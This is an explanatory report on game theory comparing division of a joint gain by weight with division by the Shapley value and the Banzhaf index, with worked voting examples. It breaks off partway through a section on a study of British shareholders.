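# Dividing a joint gain by power or by weight: the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and proportional shares

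## What does it mean to divide a gain by weight or by power?

When the members of a group can win something only by acting together, they can divide the gain by weight or by power. Dividing by weight gives each member a share in proportion to the votes, seats or money they bring. Dividing by power gives each a share according to how much they matter to winning. The two methods can give very different shares. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017), a survey of the field, opens with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two do together, since even the smallest two hold 52 per cent. The member with 15 per cent, like the member with 48, therefore needs one ally, which can be either of the other two.

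Suppose the council wins a joint gain of 100. Dividing it by weight gives the members 48, 37 and 15. If it is divided by power, they receive 33⅓ each, because all three have the same opportunities to form a winning coalition. Using power instead of weight more than doubles the smallest member's share and cuts the largest member's share by nearly a third.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the first systematic measure of voting power in 1946. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, derived a different measure from the theory of cooperative games. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of Penrose's idea in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea of voting power back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US constitution,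 who argued in a 1788 pamphlet that a state's voting power was not the same as its number of votes.

### Players, coalitions and games

A player is any person or group whose support counts as a unit, such as a shareholder, a state or a party that always votes as a block. A coalition is any set of players, including a single player and the empty set, so three players give eight coalitions and n players give 2ⁿ. The word can mislead, and Felsenthal and Machover (2003) avoid it in *A Priori Voting Power*, because in politics a coalition is an alliance that has agreed to act together. In this report, the council members with 48 and 15 per cent are a coalition even if they have never spoken to each other.

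In a simple game, every coalition either wins and is worth 1 or loses and is worth 0. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) also requires that the empty coalition loses, that the coalition of all players wins, and that adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. In the council, four coalitions win (the three pairs and the full council) and four lose (the three single members and the empty coalition).

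A simple game is weighted if its players can be given weights and a quota such that a coalition wins exactly when its weights add up to at least the quota. It is written [q; w1, ..., wn], where q is the quota and the other numbers are the players' weights. The council is [51; 48, 37, 15]. Weights can also describe a rule that never mentions them. A resolution in the 15-member United Nations Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel writes this as a quota of 39, with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the other ten. The five permanent members and four others reach 35 + 4 = 39, while all the members except one permanent member reach only 28 + 10 = 38. This description leaves out abstention, which matters in practice because a permanent member can abstain without supporting or blocking a resolution.

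Some simple games cannot be represented by weights. Suppose a legislature has two houses, one made up of A, B and C and the other of D, E and F, and acts only when a majority of each house agrees. ABDE and ACDF win, but ABCD loses because it has only one member of the second house, and ADEF loses because it has only one member of the first. The two winning coalitions together contain A and D twice and everyone else once, and so do the two losing ones. Any weights would therefore give both pairs the same total, but with a quota of q that total would have to be at least 2q for the winners and less than 2q for the losers. Dividing by weight has no meaning for this legislature unless someone supplies weights from elsewhere, whereas a measure based on the winning coalitions applies as it stands.

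A player has a swing, or is pivotal, when joining a losing coalition makes it win. In the council, the member with 15 per cent has a swing when it joins the member with 48 per cent, because their combined 63 per cent wins. It has no swing when it joins both other members, who win without it.

A null player never has a swing, but its weight can be greater than zero. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, describes a company with three large shareholders, who own 35, 34 and 17 per cent, and small investors who own the other 14 per cent. Any two of the large shareholders have a majority, while one of them backed by every small investor has at most 49 per cent. The small investors therefore have no influence, although together they own nearly as much as the third large shareholder. Luxembourg was also a null player under the qualified majority rule in the Council of Ministers of the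 European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, from 1958 to 1972. The three largest countries had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

A veto player, at the other extreme, belongs to every winning coalition, as each permanent member of the Security Council does. A veto player who can also win alone is a dictator, like a shareholder with 51 per cent under simple majority. Even a player with a tiny weight can have a veto. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives the example of a game with a quota of T and two players, with weights T − 1 and 1. If T = 100, the weights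 are 99 and 1, and neither player can win without the other, so both have a veto.

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. The council's minimal winning coalitions are its three pairs. The full council wins but is not minimal, because it would still win if any one member left. The minimal winning coalitions fully describe a simple game, since a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them. Null players belong to none of these coalitions, and veto players belong to all of them.

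### The weight share

A player's weight share is the player's weight over the total weight, times the gain:

share of player i = 100 × w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n)

Gafni and colleagues call a division roughly in proportion to weight "one possible notion of fairness" for a coalition that has formed. The formula above instead divides the gain among all the players, including those outside the winning coalition. If only the winners share in proportion to weight, and the council members with 48 and 15 per cent form the majority, they get 48/63 and 15/63 of the gain, or about 76 and 24 per cent, and the third member gets nothing. If each of the three pairs is equally likely to form and always divides by weight, the members' average shares are about 44, 38 and 18 per cent, close to their weight shares of 48, 37 and 15. Below, "weight share" refers to the division among all the players. Gamson's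 law is the claim that the parties in a coalition divide what they win in proportion to weight.

Unlike a count of swings, the formula can give different shares for the same game, because every weighted game has many representations, that is, many choices of quota and weights that make the same coalitions win. Napel lists [50; 49, 48, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1] as other representations of the council. In both, any two members win and no one wins alone, yet the weight shares are 49.5, 48.5 and 2 in the first and 33⅓ each in the second. Anyone who divides by weight therefore needs a reason to care about the particular numbers. Often the reason is obvious, because the weights record money that somebody paid or votes that somebody won. There is no such reason in the Security Council, where the 7s and 1s are only a mathematical device for representing the voting rule.

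### Two examples to keep in view

Example A, also from Napel's survey, is the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] with players A, B, C, D and E. The weights add up to 100, so the weight shares are simply 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15. Of the 32 coalitions, 13 win:

| Size | Winning coalitions, with their weight |
| --- | --- |
| Two | AB (55) |
| Three | ABC, ABD, ABE (70 each); ACD, ACE, ADE (65 each) |
| Four | ABCD, ABCE, ABDE (85 each); ACDE (80); BCDE (65) |
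| Five | ABCDE (100) |

Five of these are minimal: AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. There is no null player, since everyone is in at least one of the five, and no veto player, since no one is in all of them. A comes close to having a veto, because without A all four of the others have to agree. B has an advantage over C, D and E only in coalitions with A. A and B win together, but A and C reach only 50, one short of the quota. Without A, B needs C, D and E just as much as they need B.

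Example B is the game [51; 50, 49, 1] with players A, B and C. The winning coalitions are AB with weight 99, AC with 51 and ABC with 100, and the minimal ones are AB and AC. A is a veto player, because B and C together reach only 50, but A cannot win alone. B has 49 times the weight of C, but they have the same role in the game because each can win only with A. The weight shares are 50, 49 and 1 percent. The same game can be written more simply as [3; 2, 1, 1], which gives weight shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent.

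### Three questions under one word

Much of the disagreement over power indices comes from confusing three questions: who can change the outcome, what each player will get by bargaining, and what each player ought to get.

The question of who can change the outcome is about influence, and it makes sense even when there is nothing to share out. Members of a council that votes on a speed limit can have more or less influence, though none of them receives a share of anything. Felsenthal and Machover call this influence I-power. The usual measures of it are a priori, which means that they take account only of the voting rule. If the members with 37 and 15 per cent detest each other and never vote together, in practice every majority includes the member with 48 per cent, who has an effective veto. The a priori measures leave this out by design. Felsenthal and Machover compare equality of a priori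 power to equality before the law, which is formal and does not promise equal success.

Felsenthal and Machover call a player's expected share of a fixed prize P-power, and they use a committee of three equal members to show how it differs from influence. Under unanimity, a member can change the outcome only when both of the others are in favour, which is one case in four. Under majority rule, a member can do so whenever the other two disagree, which is two cases in four, so each member has twice as much influence. Yet if the committee is dividing 100, each member's expected share is a third under either rule, because the members are alike and the shares must add up to the whole. Influence has no fixed total, so converting it into shares takes a further step, which a theory of bargaining has to justify.

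Such a theory is hard to supply. However the council of 48, 37 and 15 divides its 100, at least one pair of members receives no more than 66⅔ between them, and that pair could reject the division and take the full 100. Felsenthal and Machover judge that no compelling and realistic general theory of bargaining exists for games of this kind with more than two players. Napel is less pessimistic and recommends different methods for different kinds of decision. He would use the Banzhaf index, a count of swings, for yes-or-no votes on a proposal that an outsider has drafted. For proposals that the members themselves shape along a scale, such as left to right, he would use the Shapley-Shubik index, which counts how often a player is pivotal when the players join one by one in random order. For a body that mainly divides a surplus, he prefers the nucleolus to both indices. The nucleolus is the division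 that makes the greatest complaint of any coalition as small as possible.

Neither influence nor bargaining strength settles what each player ought to get. A veto player may be able to extract half the gain without deserving it. Courts have nonetheless given influence some moral standing. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf 1968) reports that New York's highest court judged weighted voting in county boards by each legislator's ability to affect whether a measure passes, not by the number or fraction of votes the legislator casts. But the court was concerned with equal representation, not with dividing money. How a joint gain should be divided depends heavily on what the weights stand for. If three investors paid 48, 37 and 15 into a common fund, the one who paid 48 has a claim to more than a third, regardless of how many allies a majority takes. If the same numbers are blocks of votes that their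 holders got for free, that claim is much harder to justify.

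## How does the Shapley value turn a game into shares?

The Shapley value gives each player the average amount that the player adds when the members of a group join one by one in random order. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced it in 1953 for games in which a coalition can be worth any amount. In a simple game it goes by the name of the Shapley-Shubik index, after the paper that Shapley wrote a year later with the economist Martin Shubik. To compute it:

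1. Put the players in some order.
2. Let them join one at a time, in that order.
3. Credit the whole gain to the pivotal player, whose arrival turns the losing coalition into a winning one.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average the results. With n players there are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 orders.

Every order has exactly one pivotal player, because the empty coalition loses, the full group wins, and a winning coalition still wins when more players join.

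Example B, the game [51; 50, 49, 1], has only six orders:

| Order of joining | Total weight after each arrival | Pivotal player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so a joint gain of 100 splits into 66⅔, 16⅔ and 16⅔. Dividing the gain by weight would give them 50, 49 and 1. The Shapley value gives B just over a third of its share by weight, and C nearly 17 times its share.

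### From orders to coalitions

Example A has 120 orders, and a council of 15 has more than a trillion, so it is easier to count coalitions. Take a player i and a coalition S of s players that i swings. The player i joins exactly S in those orders where the members of S come first, in any of s! arrangements, then i, and then the other n − s − 1 players, in any of (n − s − 1)! arrangements. That makes s!(n − s − 1)! orders out of n!, so

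index of player i = the sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all coalitions S that i swings.

In a game where coalitions can be worth any amount, each term also includes the factor v(S with i) − v(S), the player's marginal contribution to S. Here v(S) is the worth of S.

With five players, a swing counts for 1/5 if the player joins nobody or all four others, 1/20 if the player joins one or three others, and 1/30 if the player joins two. The factors differ because a player is equally likely to arrive in any of the five positions, but the number of groups that could already be there varies by position. The chance of arriving third is 1/5, and six different pairs could be there already, so each pair has a 1/30 chance.

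In Example A, the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the sums are as follows.

| Player | Coalitions that the player swings | Index | Share of 100 | Weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B; BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE; BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE | 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 9/20 | 45 | 35 |
| B | A; AC, AD, AE; CDE | 1/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 1/5 | 20 | 20 |
| C | AD, AE; BDE | 2/30 + 1/20 = 7/60 | 11⅔ | 15 |

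D and E have the same role as C, so they also get 7/60 each. A receives 10 more than its weight share, and the three small players together receive 10 less than theirs. B's share equals its weight share, but this is a coincidence. If B had a weight of 16 instead of 20, the same coalitions would win and B would still get 20, although its weight share would fall to 16⅔.

### Shapley's four axioms

The random orders are one way to arrive at the value. Shapley also derived it from a short list of conditions, or axioms, on how a rule should divide the gain in every possible game. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, list them in the form that is now usual:

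- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same players face two games, and a third game gives each coalition the sum of its worths in the two, then each player's share in the third game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

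Shapley's own list had three entries, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records, because he folded efficiency and the null player condition into one.

The random-order procedure meets all four axioms. In any single order, the players' contributions add up to the worth of the full group, and a null player contributes zero. Averaging over all the orders treats players with the same role alike, and a player's average contribution in the sum of two games is the sum of their average contributions in each.

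Division by fixed weights meets two of the four conditions. It hands out the whole gain, and it is additive, since 15 per cent of two gains combined equals the sum of 15 per cent of each. But it breaks symmetry in Example B, where B and C have the same role and get 49 and 1. It also breaks the null player condition, since Luxembourg, a null player in the early Council of Ministers, would have received a seventeenth of every gain. The choice between dividing by weight and dividing by power therefore depends on symmetry and the null player condition, although additivity has attracted more criticism.

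### Why no other rule meets all four

The proof that the Shapley value is the only such rule starts with unanimity games. In a unanimity game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a fixed set T of players, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players and get nothing. Players in T all have the same role, so they get equal shares, which add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member of T therefore gets 1 divided by the number of players in T. By the same argument, the members of T split any other amount equally, even a negative one.

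Any game is a sum of such games, one for each coalition. A single player's prize is what the player is worth alone. The prize of a larger coalition is its worth minus the prizes of all the single players and smaller coalitions inside it. Game theorists call these prizes Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. In Example B, no player is worth anything alone. The pairs AB and AC have a dividend of 1 each, BC has 0, and ABC has 1 − 2 = −1.

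Additivity then finishes the proof, because each player's share in the whole game must be the sum of their shares in the pieces. In Example B, A gets 1/2 from AB and 1/2 from AC and loses 1/3 on ABC, for a total of 2/3. B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and so does C. Example A breaks into ten pieces, and A's share is 1/2 + 3/3 − 3/4 − 2/4 + 1/5 = 9/20, as before. The axioms determine the shares at every step, so any two rules that satisfy them must agree on every game.

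### Simple games and the transfer axiom

This proof does not work if the rule covers only simple games. When two simple games are added, the full group is worth 2, so the sum is never a simple game and additivity never applies. Shapley had asked whether simple games could have an axiomatic foundation of their own. Dubey (1975) showed in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* that they could.

Dubey replaced additivity with what became known as the transfer axiom. Any two simple games v and w define two more. A coalition wins in the game "v or w" if it wins in at least one of v and w, and in the game "v and w" if it wins in both. The transfer axiom requires that each player's power in "v or w" plus their power in "v and w" equals their power in v plus their power in w. Additivity implies this because every coalition has the same total worth in both pairs of games, but the transfer axiom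 involves only simple games.

Let v be the unanimity game on A and B, and w the unanimity game on A and C. Then "v or w" is Example B, and "v and w" is the unanimity game on all three players. The transfer axiom gives the indices for Example B as (1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The same method works for any simple game, since it is the "or" of the unanimity games on its minimal winning coalitions. Splitting off one of these unanimity games at a time leaves games with fewer minimal winning coalitions, until only unanimity games remain.

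Malawski (2002), in *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index*, complained that the transfer axiom was mathematically convenient but had "no natural interpretation". Einy and Haimanko's *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* sets out a plainer version that has since appeared: if a change in the rules adds the same winning coalitions to two different games, it must change each player's power by the same amount in both. Suppose that A and B together gain the right to win. If winning previously required A, B and C together, the indices go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If A and C could already win, they go from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). In both cases A and B gain 1/6 each and C loses 1/3.

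Malawski's own replacement is easier to defend as fair. It requires that when exactly one coalition changes from losing to winning, all its members gain equally and all the other players lose equally. He proved that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that sums to 1, meets this requirement, treats players with the same role equally and satisfies the null player condition.

Other results replace one axiom with another. Einy and Haimanko drop the requirement that the indices sum to 1 and require only that whenever one player gains power, another loses some. They keep transfer and equal treatment, and they strengthen the null player condition so that a dictator has an index of 1. Abe needs the transfer axiom only for games without veto players, provided that the index gives the same result for the power to pass proposals as for the power to block them. The Shapley-Shubik index meets this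 condition because the player who is pivotal for passing a proposal in one order is pivotal for blocking it in the reverse order, and both orders count equally.

### Is additivity a fairness principle?

The usual complaint about additivity is that it concerns how a rule behaves across different games, but people dividing a gain have only one game. Nobody in Example B can object that a division doesn't match the sum of the divisions of two other games.

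Shapley and Shubik gave a partial justification for additivity in a note to *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. If a committee system consists of two strictly independent parts, evaluating the whole should give the same result as evaluating the parts separately. *Social choice with transfers* (2025) makes the same argument with a town that has to find sites for an airport and a power plant. If the two decisions do not affect each other, it should not matter whether the town settles them together or one by one. If a regulation sets a minimum distance between the two sites, the decisions are no longer independent and the argument for additivity does not apply.

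This is a good reason to want additivity for an airport and a power plant, but a weaker one in the uniqueness proof, where the separate parts are mathematical pieces of a single game. The players in Example B never face the piece in which A, B and C together lose 1. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) at least shows that, to determine the value of one game, the axioms need to be applied only to that game, its subgames (the games that remain when some players are absent) and their sums and differences.

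Young (1982) showed in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* that additivity is unnecessary, and published the result in a journal in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's share must not fall. It follows that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must get the same share in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

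Example B shows how the argument works when compared with a game in which every pair is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 2. In that game all three have the same role, so each gets 2/3. A adds 0 when alone, 1 to B, 1 to C and 1 to the pair BC. A adds the same amounts in Example B, so A must get 2/3 there too. B and C have the same role in Example B, so they split the remaining 1/3 equally. The general proof writes any game as a symmetric game minus multiples of unanimity games and removes the subtracted games one by one in this way.

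A person in a single dispute can also appeal to strong monotonicity by asking, "I contribute at least as much as before, so why am I getting less?" Some well-known rules fail even a weaker version of this condition. Young cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which the full group's gain rises and every smaller coalition's worth stays the same, but the nucleolus gives one player less.

After Young's theorem, critics of the Shapley value can focus on the idea that a share should depend on contributions alone. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, argues that the null player condition may be too strong, since a member of a society who cannot contribute may still have a claim to part of what it produces. He relaxes the condition so that a null player gets a fixed fraction of an equal share. The only rule that satisfies this condition and the other three axioms is a mixture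 of the Shapley value and equal division. If the fraction were one half, Luxembourg, a null player in the Council of six, would have received 8⅓ of every 100. Supporters of weight shares also think that shares should depend on more than contributions, but they want to reward something that is not part of the game.

### Do random orders describe anything real?

Real majorities do not form in random order, because parties negotiate in groups and some never consider working together. If the three members of the council [51; 48, 37, 15] always line up from left to right with the smallest in the middle, the member with 15 per cent is pivotal every time.

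Shapley and Shubik interpreted the order more specifically, as players joining from the keenest supporter of a proposal to the least keen. As Napel explains, the pivotal player is then the least enthusiastic member whose support the proposal needs, and so the one most able to demand changes to its details. Giving every order an equal chance means that, before anyone knows the issue, each player is as likely as any other to be keen or reluctant. Ordering players by enthusiasm makes sense for a law on fishing quotas, but it makes less sense for dividing 100 among the players, because nobody is keen on a division or reluctant about it until they know their own share.

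In a related interpretation, the players are placed on a line of policies, for instance from low to high spending, and each player's favourite policy is drawn independently from the same distribution. In the council of 48, 37 and 15, the member in the middle always gets its favourite policy, because it can join either neighbour to outvote the other. Each member is in the middle a third of the time, which equals its index. In Example A, the players can split 50 to 50, so there isn't always a single pivotal player. If they stand in the order A, C, B, D, E, then B is pivotal counting from the left and C is pivotal counting from the right, and no policy between C's and B's favourites can be beaten.

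The formula also follows from a model of voting in which the players have no order. Suppose that each player supports a proposal with the same probability p, independently of the others. For a given player, the chance that exactly the s members of S are in favour among the remaining players is p^s(1 − p)^(n − s − 1). If p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this chance averages s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. So the index is a player's chance of deciding the vote when proposals range evenly from very unpopular to very popular. Drawing p separately for each player gives the Banzhaf index instead.

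None of these models accurately describes a particular parliament, and Shapley did not intend the value to do so. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he called it an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A defender can also point out that the axioms do not involve the order in which players join, so the value does not depend on any assumption about how coalitions form.

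But the equal chances ensure that the Shapley value satisfies the symmetry axiom. Abe gives an example of a rule that satisfies efficiency, the null player condition and the transfer axiom but uses only two orders, one fixed order and its reverse, each with probability one half. In Example B, with A, B, C as the fixed order, B is pivotal in one direction and A in the other, so A and B get 50 each and C gets nothing, although B and C have the same role. If the chances are made more realistic, for example to reflect which parties like each other, players with the same role under the rules will sometimes get different shares.

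## How does the Banzhaf index count power, and how does it differ from Shapley's?

The Banzhaf index leaves out the order in which players join and only counts swings. It is the fraction of the coalitions of the other players that a player turns from losing to winning by joining them. With n players, the other n − 1 can form 2^(n − 1) coalitions, since each of them is either in or out, so

Banzhaf index of player i = (number of coalitions that i swings) / 2^(n − 1).

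In Example B, the game [51; 50, 49, 1], B and C can form four coalitions: the empty one, B, C and BC. A swings all of them except the empty one, so A's index is 3/4. B swings only the coalition of A alone, because B and C together still lose, and A and C already win without B. C also swings only A, so B and C have an index of 1/4 each.

In larger games, a quicker way to count a player's swings is to subtract the number of winning coalitions without the player from the number with the player. Any coalition that wins without the player also wins when the player joins, so these pairs cancel and leave only the coalitions that need the player. Example A, the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], has 13 winning coalitions. A belongs to 12 of them and has 12 − 1 = 11 swings, B belongs to 9 and has 9 − 4 = 5, and C, D and E each belong to 8 and have 8 − 5 = 3. Each player could swing at most 16 coalitions.

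| Player | Swings | Absolute Banzhaf index | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index | Weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example A: A | 11 of 16 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 5 of 16 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, D and E, each | 3 of 16 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.117 | 0.15 |
| Example B: A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
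| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

### Why the values need rescaling

The absolute values add up to 25/16 in Example A and 5/4 in Example B, so they cannot serve as shares of a gain. Every order of joining has exactly one pivotal player, but a vote can have several players who could each reverse the result, or none. In Example B, if A and B vote yes and C votes no, the proposal passes, and either A or B could have stopped it. If all three members of the council of 48, 37 and 15 vote yes, no member could have changed the result alone. The total is 3/4 for three players who must all agree, and about 3.1 for 15 equal members under majority rule.

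To split a gain of 100, one has to divide each value by the total, which gives the normalised index. The shares are then 44, 20, 12, 12 and 12 in Example A and 60, 20 and 20 in Example B. But the normalised index loses two properties of the original.

The normalised index no longer gives a player's probability of deciding a vote. Suppose A, B and C switch from a rule that requires all three to agree to the rule of Example B. B has one swing out of a possible four under both rules, so B's chance of deciding a vote does not change. But B's normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/5, because A now has three swings instead of one.

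The normalised index also fails the transfer axiom, which the absolute index satisfies. Let v again be the game that A and B must win together, and w the game that A and C must win together. A's absolute index is 1/2 in each, 3/4 in "v or w" (Example B) and 1/4 in "v and w" (which needs all three players). The axiom requires the first two values to have the same sum as the last two, and both sums are 1. After normalising, the sums are 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and 3/5 + 1/3 = 14/15.

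Napel reports that Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1979 that the absolute Banzhaf index is the only index that satisfies the transfer axiom and the null player condition, treats players alike whatever their names, and has values that add up to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n − 1). The Shapley-Shubik index meets the same conditions except the last, and its values add up to 1 instead. If winning requires all of a particular group of t players and nobody else, each of them therefore gets 1/t from Shapley and 1/2^(t − 1) from Banzhaf. Napel concedes that Banzhaf's condition on the total is artificial. Nobody would start by demanding it, whereas people who divide a gain do want the shares to add up to the whole.

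### The chance of deciding a vote

A player's absolute index is the chance that the player's vote decides the result when every other player votes yes or no independently with even odds. Under that assumption, every coalition of yes-voters among the other players is equally likely, so the index counts them all equally.

The absolute Banzhaf index β also gives the player's chance of being on the winning side. With probability β, the player decides the vote and so always wins. Otherwise the other players settle the result, and the player agrees with it half the time. The chance of being on the winning side is therefore β + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2 + β/2. In Example A this is 84 per cent for A, 66 per cent for B and 59 per cent for each of the others, while a null player is on the winning side half the time, by luck. Lionel Penrose started from this chance when he defined power in 1946. According to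 Felsenthal and Machover, he measured a voter's power by how far the chance of winning exceeds one half, and in a 1952 book he doubled that number, which gives the absolute Banzhaf index.

This link between winning and deciding depends on each member being equally likely to vote yes or no. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of a committee in which 90 per cent of the members vote yes. Those members get the result they want, but none of them could have changed it alone.

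In his 1965 article, Banzhaf counted combinations of votes without mentioning coins, and he denied making any assumption about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count all combinations equally. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx likewise argue in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (2002) that power indices in general look like mathematical definitions but ultimately depend on a statistical model of voting.

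### Independent votes or a common probability

The American mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that one voting model can produce both indices, depending on how the players' probabilities of voting yes are set. If all players share the same unknown probability, a player's chance of deciding the vote equals the Shapley-Shubik index. If each player's probability is drawn separately, that chance equals the absolute Banzhaf index.

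In Example B, C decides the vote when A votes yes and B votes no. With separate probabilities, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With a common probability p, the chance is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over all values of p. A decides the vote unless both B and C vote no. The chance is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 with separate probabilities and 1 − (1 − p)² with a common one, which averages 2/3.

A common probability makes one-sided votes more likely, because the proposal may be so good that everyone likes it or so bad that nobody does. If A in Example A faces four voters who each toss a coin, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 yes votes are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Under a common probability, each of these chances is 1/5.

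Felsenthal and Machover object that the common probability is not really a priori, because it assumes the voters are like clones. But independence is also an assumption about the voters. It suits a body whose members have unrelated interests, while a common probability suits members who judge proposals by much the same standards.

### The same ranking, but different sizes

In a weighted game, the two indices rank the players in the same order. Suppose i weighs at least as much as j. For every coalition that j swings, i swings one of the same size: the same coalition if i is not in it, or the one with j in place of i if i is. Player i's index is therefore at least as high as j's, however the index weights coalitions of different sizes.

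Outside weighted games, the two indices can rank players differently. Napel cites an example of Straffin's in which a proposal must pass two committees of four. In the first, each member has one vote and two votes are enough. In the second, the members have 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and three votes are needed. A member of the first committee has a higher absolute Banzhaf index than a one-vote member of the second (0.188 against 0.172), but a lower Shapley-Shubik index (0.093 against 0.105).

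The two indices can give very different shares even when they rank the members in the same order. In Example A the normalised Banzhaf shares are within one percentage point of the Shapley shares, and in Example B they are within seven. In the United Nations Security Council, ignoring abstention, each permanent member has 848 swings out of 16,384 and each of the ten elected members has 84. The normalised Banzhaf index therefore gives the elected members 16.5 per cent of the total together, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives them 1.9 per cent.

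This is because Shapley's formula gives very different weights to coalitions of different sizes. An elected member swings only coalitions of eight, made up of all five permanent members and three other elected ones. The other 14 members can form 3,003 groups of eight, so each counts for very little. A permanent member can also swing the group of all 14 others. There is only one such group, and it supplies a third of the permanent member's Shapley-Shubik index.

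The American sociologist James Coleman objected to this in 1971. According to Leech's *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Coleman saw no reason why a coalition's size should matter when measuring a player's ability to turn defeat into victory. One answer is that, under the common-probability assumption, near-unanimous votes are quite common and a lone veto often decides the result. If voters toss coins instead, near-unanimous votes almost never happen.

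### When two players merge

Two players may agree to act as one, as when two shareholders pool their shares in a holding company. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) uses such mergers to replace Dubey and Shapley's condition on the total with an intuitive one. The merged pair's absolute Banzhaf index equals the sum of the two players' indices before they merged.

When players i and j merge into one, their combined Banzhaf power, measured as a fraction of the coalitions a player can join, stays the same. If a coalition S of the other players loses on its own but wins with both i and j, the merged player has one swing. Before the merger, i could join S or S with j, and j could join S or S with i, and they had exactly two swings between them, whichever of these coalitions win. For example, if i alone is enough to make S win and j is not, then i swings both S and S with j,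 while j swings neither. The merger therefore halves the number of swings, but it also halves the number of coalitions a player can join, so the fraction doesn't change.

Shapley's formula gives different weights to S and to S with j added, so this cancellation fails. In Example B, B and C each have a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/6, or 1/3 together. If they merge, the new game has two players of weight 50 who need each other, and the merged player's index is 1/2. Their combined absolute Banzhaf index is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 before the merger, and the merged player's is also 1/2. Merging can also lower the Shapley-Shubik index. If three players must all agree and two of them merge, the pair's index falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while its absolute Banzhaf index stays at 1/2.

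Dividing a gain by the Banzhaf index requires rescaling it, and the property no longer holds after rescaling. When B and C merge, A's absolute index falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so the total falls from 5/4 to 1, and the pair's share of a gain of 100 rises from 40 to 50. So players can gain or lose money by merging under either index.

A looser agreement has different effects. Gelman considers nine voters with one vote each, who all vote by tossing a coin. Under simple majority, each voter has a 0.273 probability of deciding the result. If five agree to vote as most of the five prefer, the probability is 0.375 for each of them and zero for the other four, so the average across all nine falls to 0.208. If all nine then form three blocs of three, each voter's probability is 0.250, which is still lower than with no blocs.

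### A test on shareholders

Leech tried to find out which index better describes real power. He studied 444 large British companies in which no shareholder had a majority, using data from 1985 and 1986 on all holdings above 0.25 per cent. The smaller holdings were unknown, so he calculated each index twice, once assuming that as few shareholders as possible held the remaining shares, and once assuming that an infinite number of tiny shareholders did.

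Leech relied on experts for evidence of who really controlled a company. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in a 1932 study of American corporations, had concluded from contested votes, press reports and Wall Street opinion that about 20 per cent of the shares was usually enough for control. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling holding as 30 per cent. Leech therefore required the largest shareholder's index to be close to 1 almost always for holdings above 30 per cent, often between 20 and 30, sometimes between 15 and 20, and almost never below 15. The index also had to vary with the size of the second-largest holding.

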